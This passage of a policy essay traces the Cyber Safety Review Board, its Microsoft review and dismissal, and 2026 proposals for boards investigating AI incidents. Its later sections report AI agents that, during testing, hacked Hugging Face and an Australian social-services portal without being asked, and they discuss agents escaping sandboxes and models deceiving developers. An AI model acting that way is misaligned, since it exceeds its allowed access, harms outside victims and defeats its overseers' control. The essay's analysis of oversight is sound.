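Trey Herr, who directed the Atlantic Council's cyber programme, nevertheless agreed with her in *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). He argued that agencies were better placed to declassify information than the board was to run secret and public inquiries side by side.

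Herr wanted half the members to be full-time and half part-time, under a full-time chair. The full-time members would provide enough independent votes to take on controversial cases, while the part-time members would bring current knowledge of industry and government. He also wanted the board to publish its criteria for choosing incidents and to study the failed systems rather than the attackers. Police and intelligence agencies already pursue attackers, so this would give the board a distinct job even when an incident was a crime.

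### Subpoenas and a permanent statute

Wheeler supported giving the board subpoena power only if it became independent. In the hearing record, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), she said that the board as it then stood "absolutely should not" have the power, because executives might use it against competitors and officials might use it to regulate indirectly. But she thought an independent board would need to compel evidence. She recalled lawyers telling her to shut up while she was trying to contain an attack, and said that the real answers often lay about three layers below what companies disclosed.

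Miller shared her concern about competitors and had two other objections. He thought it was too early to say what the board would lack, because CISA was still writing rules under a 2022 law on which incidents companies must report. He also feared that subpoenas would damage CISA's cooperative relationship with industry. Herr replied that incident reports were like the labels on a folder, and an investigation supplied the contents. Miller's concern about CISA's relationship with industry applies mainly to a board that remains within CISA, which Wheeler did not want.

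The department had already drafted a bill that used subpoenas partly as an incentive. Nobody could use information that a company volunteered as the basis for a lawsuit or enforcement action against it, but information that the board had to subpoena would have no such protection. Knake and colleagues had left open how to encourage candour without excusing poor security, and this was one answer. Miller's members wanted protection for everything the board obtained, which would have removed the reward for cooperating early.

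A statute would also give the board a steadier budget and a more secure existence. Senator Maggie Hassan asked why Congress should make it permanent when, by her count, at least 14 government bodies already reviewed cyber incidents. Herr answered that the board could look for causes without assigning fault, choose cases without political or commercial pressure, and return to old incidents that still mattered. At the time, though, the president or the secretary chose its cases. Wheeler added that companies' own reports tended to disappear from the internet when they no longer suited them.

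Blumenthal raised a different problem, saying that many of the NTSB's excellent recommendations were not carried out. Herr suggested that Congress might require two or three key agencies to consider the cyber board's findings. He also wanted the board to review its own structure every five years and eventually leave the Department of Homeland Security.

### The Microsoft report

The department released the board's third review on April 2, 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. This was less than three months after the hearing.

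When someone logs in to an online mailbox, the provider issues a digital token, signed with a secret key, that proves who the user is. Hackers linked to China obtained a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and used it to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw allowed it to open company and government accounts too. In May and June 2023 the hackers entered the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

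State Department staff noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, because the department had paid extra for a more detailed log and they had written their own alarm to monitor it. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) traces the problem to 2021, when Microsoft stopped replacing such keys by hand after an outage, before it had finished an automatic system. Other large cloud companies had defences that Microsoft lacked. The board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

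They also found that the company had misled its customers about the cause. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the hackers had probably taken the key from a file saved during a system crash. It soon realised it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, and in November it admitted to the board that the statement was inaccurate. It did not correct the statement publicly until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

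Wheeler's charge that the board avoided controversy does not fit this review, its third. She acknowledged in her testimony that the third review was under way, so she was judging the board on its first two. In the third, the board criticised one of the world's most powerful companies and traced the failures in the company's processes, much as she had asked. The board's part-time members did this without subpoenas, which weakens her argument that it could not do serious work in its existing form.

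There was still a case for reform, because a company with less at stake than Microsoft might have refused to cooperate. The board's members said Microsoft had cooperated fully, but it had strong reasons to, since the US government was both a victim and a major customer. Even Microsoft cited attorney-client privilege when the board asked how it was deciding whether to correct its statement. A subpoena might not have helped there, because courts generally respect that privilege.

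The board's membership also created a conflict of interest. Adkins worked for Google, one of Microsoft's main competitors, so she withdrew from the review, which left the board without her expertise. Wheeler's concern about openness still applied too, because the board cites anonymous sources even for basic facts such as how many organisations the hackers had reached.

The review was also hard to call blame-free. The board assigned no legal liability, but it blamed Microsoft's decisions and recommended that the company's chief executive hold senior officers accountable for reforms. Companies in later cases might reasonably have hesitated to volunteer as much information.

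### Dismissal and absence

The board next began reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that had penetrated American telephone companies, but never finished. Rosenzweig (2026) recounts in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that President Trump disbanded the board on January 21, 2025, his first full day in office. The Department of Homeland Security had ended all memberships of its advisory committees, saying it wanted to eliminate the misuse of resources and put national security first. A TechCrunch headline the next day quoted a description of the decision as "horribly shortsighted". Later in 2025, a group of senators asked the department to restore the board.

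The stated reason is hard to reconcile with this board, which had cost about $2.8 million a year and was examining a foreign intelligence operation. The dismissals also showed the weakness of basing the board on an executive order. If a statute had established it, the administration would have had to ask Congress to abolish it, although officials could still have dismissed members or left their seats empty.

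Paul Rosenzweig, who had called for an independent board in 2018, returned to the subject on November 20, 2026, after a week of computer failures. Microsoft's Outlook email service had been down for nearly a day, the FAA had halted flights nationwide, and systems had failed at JPMorgan Chase and on the National Security Agency's classified network. Microsoft blamed a configuration problem, and the transportation secretary blamed a router. Rosenzweig thought these explanations might be accurate but were self-serving. He wanted independent investigators to find out whether the failures were connected, and to test a growing suspicion that they resulted from deploying AI and rushing to fix flaws that AI had found.

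The old board would not have answered him quickly. It had spent more than seven months on the Microsoft breach, and it could only have asked JPMorgan for its records.

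## Proposals to investigate AI incidents in the same way, 2023 to 2026

The first proposals for learning from AI incidents, in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, were mainly about reporting, as the first cyber proposals had been in 1991. In 2024 Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, which recommended combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Companies would have to report the types of incident defined by law and could volunteer others. Members of the public could report harm that a company had missed or chosen not to report. Dixon and Frase also proposed an investigative board to work alongside this system and find out why incidents happened.

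Alejandro Ortega's proposal of March 2025 was narrower and stricter. It dealt with threats to national security and borrowed from the rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous life-science research. Before releasing a powerful model, a developer would have to argue in writing that the model did not endanger national security. The developer would later have to report any incidents to a government agency, which would help change the developer's safety procedures. The agency would do work that aviation divides between the FAA and the NTSB, so it might have to judge procedures it had helped write.

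Existing laws deal mostly with reporting. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. None of the three creates an independent investigator. The AI Office can ask a company for more information, but it also enforces the AI Act, so the company's lawyers would answer cautiously.

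In June 2026 three members of the House introduced a bill for another reporting system, a federal programme to which AI developers could voluntarily disclose weaknesses in their models. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, the announcement from Representative Deborah Ross's office, cites the National Vulnerability Database as a precedent. A list of flaws in AI models would probably have the same limits as that database.

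### The hacks of 2026 and the two bills

The demand for an investigator grew after a series of hacks by AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that several of its models, during internal testing, had attacked the data systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta carried out other hacks within the same six months.

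These events resemble air accidents more closely than ordinary cyberattacks do. Christopher Hart's objection that cyberattacks are usually deliberate applies less to them, because in many of the AI cases no human had asked the agent to break into anything. There may be no culprit for the police to pursue, so an investigator could concentrate on why the safeguards failed.

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a five-person board. The president would nominate the members, the Senate would confirm them, and each would serve for five years. A single party could hold at most three of the seats. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would work separately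 from regulatory reviews and enforcement, and would not assign legal fault or liability.

The board would mainly review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It would also study near misses, in which someone "narrowly averted" an unauthorized hack. For example, an agent might escape from a sandbox, the isolated environment in which a company tests it, before a second barrier stopped it. The board would also examine weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal regulation, so it could criticise regulators as the NTSB does. It would have to coordinate with the secretary of commerce, whose department includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology. That relationship could become awkward if the institute's own security guidance contributed to an incident.

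Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on November 17, a few days after the Microsoft and FAA failures. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported the bill the next day, along with proposals for safeguards on the federal government's own AI agents. According to Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, the bill would set up a new body inside CISA, the National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. Its job would be to "determine root causes" and suggest how to prevent similar incidents.

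Putting the board inside CISA would repeat one of the CSRB's weaknesses, because CISA helps protect federal networks and a board may need to examine its work. But the new board would have a statute, which the CSRB lacked. Robert Silvers, who chaired the CSRB, told Hanson that many people in cybersecurity hoped the new Congress would take up the bill.

The ROOT CAUSE Act may suit accidents better than Markey's bill because it covers cyber and AI incidents in general. Lauren Zabierek, formerly of CISA, told Hanson that "software doesn't have to be hacked to cause harm". The CSRB could probably have investigated harm that didn't involve hacking too, because its charter relied on a 2016 presidential directive that defined a significant incident by its likely harm, whether or not there was a hacker. But all three reviews it completed concerned a security flaw or an attack.

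The bill's name revives the term "root cause", which Knake and colleagues disliked, although its official title uses the plural. Microsoft's November outage illustrates their objection to the term. In its preliminary report, the company attributed the outage to a defect it had introduced in July, a surge in traffic, and the loss of nearly 14 percent of capacity, which was already offline for an unrelated reason. A board looking for one root cause might have stopped at the defect.

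Markey's design is easier to compare with the CSRB and with what Wheeler requested in her 2024 testimony.

| | CSRB | Wheeler's 2024 requests | Markey's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Part of Homeland Security | Independent and non-partisan | Separate from regulators; limit of three members from one party |
| Members | Fifteen part-time officials and executives | Full-time | Five, with Senate confirmation and five-year terms |
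| Staff | About five people, from CISA | More than five, including technical specialists | Engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts |
| Evidence | Voluntary cooperation | Subpoenas, rarely used | Subpoenas |
| Cases | Officials choose | Harder and more controversial incidents | Hacks by AI agents, near misses and wider weaknesses |

Markey's bill meets most of Wheeler's conditions, including independence. The ROOT CAUSE Act fits her views less well because it would place investigations in CISA. Both comparisons are inferences from her views on cyber incidents, since the 2021 report, the 2022 manual and her 2024 testimony, including her answer to Senator Jacky Rosen about AI, do not propose a board for AI incidents.

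Neither bill is likely to pass soon. Both are in committee and must be reintroduced if they have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, had earlier asked for a review of the CSRB's structure before it was restored, because he saw no way of preventing conflicts of interest. Other AI bills have also moved slowly. None of the 11 that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would require developers to report incidents and undergo outside audits.

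### The Services Australia breach

In June 2026 OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the country's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not notify him until September 10, when it sent its findings to a general government email inbox. OpenAI publicly confirmed the breach on September 23, and Johnson reported it together with Markey's bill.

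More than a month therefore passed before OpenAI knew what its agents had done, and between 10 and 40 more days before it told Australia. A reporting rule could have shortened only the second delay. Under an immediate-notification rule like the NTSB's, OpenAI would have told Australia in August. A 15-day limit might have changed little, since OpenAI would have met it if it had discovered the breach in the last few days of August. To explain the first delay, investigators could ask what records the company kept of its agents' actions and why nobody noticed the breach sooner.

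OpenAI was the obvious party to report the breach, but California's law probably did not require it to. Critical safety incidents under the law include loss of control over a model when this causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. A breach of a statistics portal would not ordinarily meet either test.

Markey's board would also have trouble taking the case. The portal was not part of a US federal information system or, on an ordinary reading, of American critical infrastructure. The breach was not a near miss either, because nobody stopped the agents in time. The board could perhaps use it as evidence in a study of regulatory gaps, but that would be a less direct way to establish what had happened. The ROOT CAUSE Act's board would also be unlikely to choose an Australian portal, because the board would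 belong to an agency that protects American networks.

The Hugging Face attack would be easier for Markey's board to investigate. The US government counts information technology as a critical infrastructure sector, and Hugging Face distributes software to many other companies. But the board's lawyers might still have to argue that an attack on one such company was an attack on infrastructure. Congress could avoid this argument by letting the board investigate any serious hack by an American developer's agents, wherever the victim was.

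Investigating an incident abroad would still require cooperation between governments. Under aviation's treaty, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries of its manufacturer and operator can send representatives. A similar treaty for AI would let Australian investigators lead an inquiry while a US board collected evidence from OpenAI. No such treaty exists, so an Australian investigator seeking OpenAI's internal records might have to rely on the company's goodwill or a slow request through the courts.

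### Whether existing law is enough

On December 2, 2026, House Oversight members held a hearing on the AI hacks, and several speakers doubted that Congress needed new laws. In *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, Johnson (2026) reports that Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, first wanted to know where existing laws fell short, and pointed to those against fraud, theft and unauthorized access to computers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, agreed that regulators should use the powers they already had.

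The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, may not help much with these cases. A person is criminally liable only if they intended to gain unauthorized access, and in many of the incidents no human intended this. Hawley has suggested changing the law to make developers criminally liable for hacks by their agents. That would give companies a strong reason to control their tests, but it would also give their engineers a reason not to talk to investigators. Wheeler's remark about jail raises the same problem for a cyber board.

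Chilson made a better argument for civil enforcement, saying that the incidents "trace back to human decisions" because people had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives and supervised the tests. The law could require those people to take reasonable care. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that Chilson wanted the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to investigate developers' security. If current law gave developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harm, he said, the commission could establish a clear duty to reduce grave risks.

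This argument can also support an independent board. If people's decisions led to the hacks, someone has to find out which decisions mattered and why they seemed reasonable at the time. The Federal Trade Commission could obtain some of that information, but a company facing a penalty would try to limit what it disclosed. The commission might also settle before establishing every technical cause. A board would not need to prove a violation and could publish lessons for other developers. Chilson and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, have said companies contributed to the hacks by deliberately lowering safeguards during tests. A board could examine whether those tests needed access to the open internet.

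Burlison also worried that a regulation might take two or three years to develop, by which time the technology would have changed. This is a reasonable objection to detailed rules about models, but it applies less to a law that creates a board and gives it powers, since the board could adapt its methods to each case.

Other witnesses wanted stronger requirements before and after an incident. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, called on Congress to require testing, incident reports and access for independent evaluators. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, discussed three recent cyber incidents and one outage in his written testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026). At the hearing he said the government might see private-sector incidents only through a "soda straw" until CISA implemented the 2022 reporting law.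 A board in CISA would depend partly on the reports required by that law to find its cases.

House Democrats promised to open their own investigations of AI companies in January. A congressional committee can issue subpoenas and may act sooner than a board that does not yet exist. But its members belong to parties that disagree about regulation, and the committee would have no duty to avoid assigning blame. It could reveal important facts without producing a technical account that engineers at other companies could use.

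### Evidence, repetition and harm without a crash site

An AI company usually holds most of the evidence about what its agents did. Johnson notes that companies let outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research examine their systems, but control the scope, terms and timing of the work. Markey argued that companies have "little incentive to disclose their failures", and that the public was learning details piecemeal. After a later incident involving a wiki, OpenAI said it was past time to define standards for sharing such incidents. On September 9, the day before it notified Australia, it had also urged congressional offices to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", according to an email described in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

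A subpoena would help only if the company still had the records. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced days after OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face attack, would require developers to report incidents, preserve forensic records and be able to shut down their models immediately. Preserving records would serve the same purpose as the NTSB's rule against disturbing wreckage. Investigators would want the exact version of the model, its instructions and permissions, and a log of each action it took. Without a clear rule, a company might delete the logs on schedule or replace the model before investigators asked for either.

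Investigators would also need the company's engineers to explain the system. The NTSB's party system is one way to use that expertise. But many of the people able to check the engineers' explanations would have worked for the company or one of its rivals, so Garbarino's concern about conflicts of interest would apply to the board's staff as well as its members.

Even with good records, investigators might be unable to make a model repeat what it did. Many AI systems choose partly at random among possible outputs, and an agent's next step depends on what it finds on a website or network that may since have changed. But investigators can learn from an incident without repeating it, as they do with plane crashes. They can establish the sequence of events from a complete log, much as they would from a flight recorder, and run the preserved model many times in a safe copy of the environment to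 see how often it does something similar. If it misbehaves in 3 of 1,000 trials, they have learned something about the risk, though they may still not know why it misbehaved in the original case. A model's own explanation would be weak evidence, since it may not accurately describe the process that produced the action.

A board would be less useful for harm spread thinly over many people. Suppose an AI hiring tool unfairly rejects one in 50 qualified applicants at thousands of companies. No applicant could see the pattern, and no single rejection would justify a major investigation. Dixon and Frase's citizen reports might reveal the pattern if enough applicants suspected the tool, and a board could then study the trend, as the NTSB has done with groups of accidents. Statistical audits would often find such harm sooner, because auditors can compare outcomes without waiting for complaints.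 Markey's board, with its focus on hacks, would probably leave the hiring tool to regulators and the courts.
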